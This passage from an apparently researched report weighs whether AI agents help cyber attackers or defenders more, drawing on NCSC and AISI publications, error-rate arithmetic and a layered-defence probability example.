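Threat models that leave out defenders can't show whether AI helps attackers or defenders more overall, and experts disagree on that question. In September 2026, Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued that attackers can use agents more freely than defenders can. Martin reports that Chismon began with security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that offensive problems are technical and defensive ones are political.

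Chismon argues that an attacker's agent gets a clear signal of whether an exploit worked, while a defender's agent often can't tell whether it has made a network safer. Chismon adds that mistakes do more harm to defenders. A failed exploit may have no further effect, but a bad patch or firewall rule can shut down the business it was meant to protect, so a person has to approve each defensive action and take responsibility for it.

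Attackers can tolerate far more errors than defenders. For example, a defensive agent that acts on 1,000 alerts a year and is right 99 percent of the time makes ten mistakes, any of which could take a company offline. An attacking agent that targets 1,000 companies and fails 99 percent of the time still gets into ten. The difference is smaller for spies, who may have only one target and a strong need for secrecy.

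Defenders can benefit from AI before an attack begins. New Zealand's NCSC's *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* suggests that defenders use AI to check their own code and strengthen it before release. A software maker has the source code, which many attackers lack, and can test a fix on a copy without endangering a live system. An agent looking for flaws in that copy gets almost as clear a signal as an attacker's agent does. One fix can also protect every customer who installs it.

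In *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, AISI and the NCSC add faster detection and automated responses to the list, and say that preparing now could help defenders keep their advantage. Chismon's objections apply much more to automated responses than to finding flaws before release.

Attackers need only one usable flaw at each stage of an attack, which favours them, but they have to get through every stage, which favours defenders. If a system has three layers of protection with 50 flaws each, and an attacker has an independent 20 percent chance of finding any given flaw, the attacker is almost certain to get through all three layers. If defenders remove 45 flaws from each layer, the attacker's chance is still 30 percent. If they remove 49, it drops below 1 percent. The last few repairs reduce the risk far more than the first few dozen, so defenders could fix flaws at a record rate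 for some time before attacks became much less likely to succeed.

Some people doubt that AI attacks require a new kind of defence. MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) argues against fighting AI with AI and points out that WannaCry spread by itself, without AI, to an estimated 3 to 16 million computers. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw it exploited two months before the outbreak. Ordinary measures that stop a worm, such as patching and closing unnecessary connections, would also stop many of the agents seen in autumn 2026. They may be less effective against an agent that can do original research, as the Astra models did on the Zero Energy network.

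Computer Weekly describes the British government's planned Cyber Shield, an automated defence system in which some agents would look for weaknesses and others would defend against them, without necessarily needing a person. The NCSC is helping to build it, but Chismon says nobody yet knows how to make autonomous defensive actions safe enough. Chismon advises organisations to keep improving their security in the traditional way, to begin with low-risk uses of AI, such as summarising reports for analysts, and to judge anything more ambitious partly by how easily they could reverse a mistake.

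In the short term, attackers probably gain more than defenders on live networks, because they can use agents at once while defenders still need approval. In the longer term, makers of modern software could gain more, if customers install the fixes. A water company that depends on twenty-year-old control software may get no fixes, because the maker has stopped supporting it or no longer exists. The NCSC warned in 2025 of a growing divide between organisations that can keep pace with AI-enabled threats and those that can't. The same advance in AI could make the first group safer while exposing the second.
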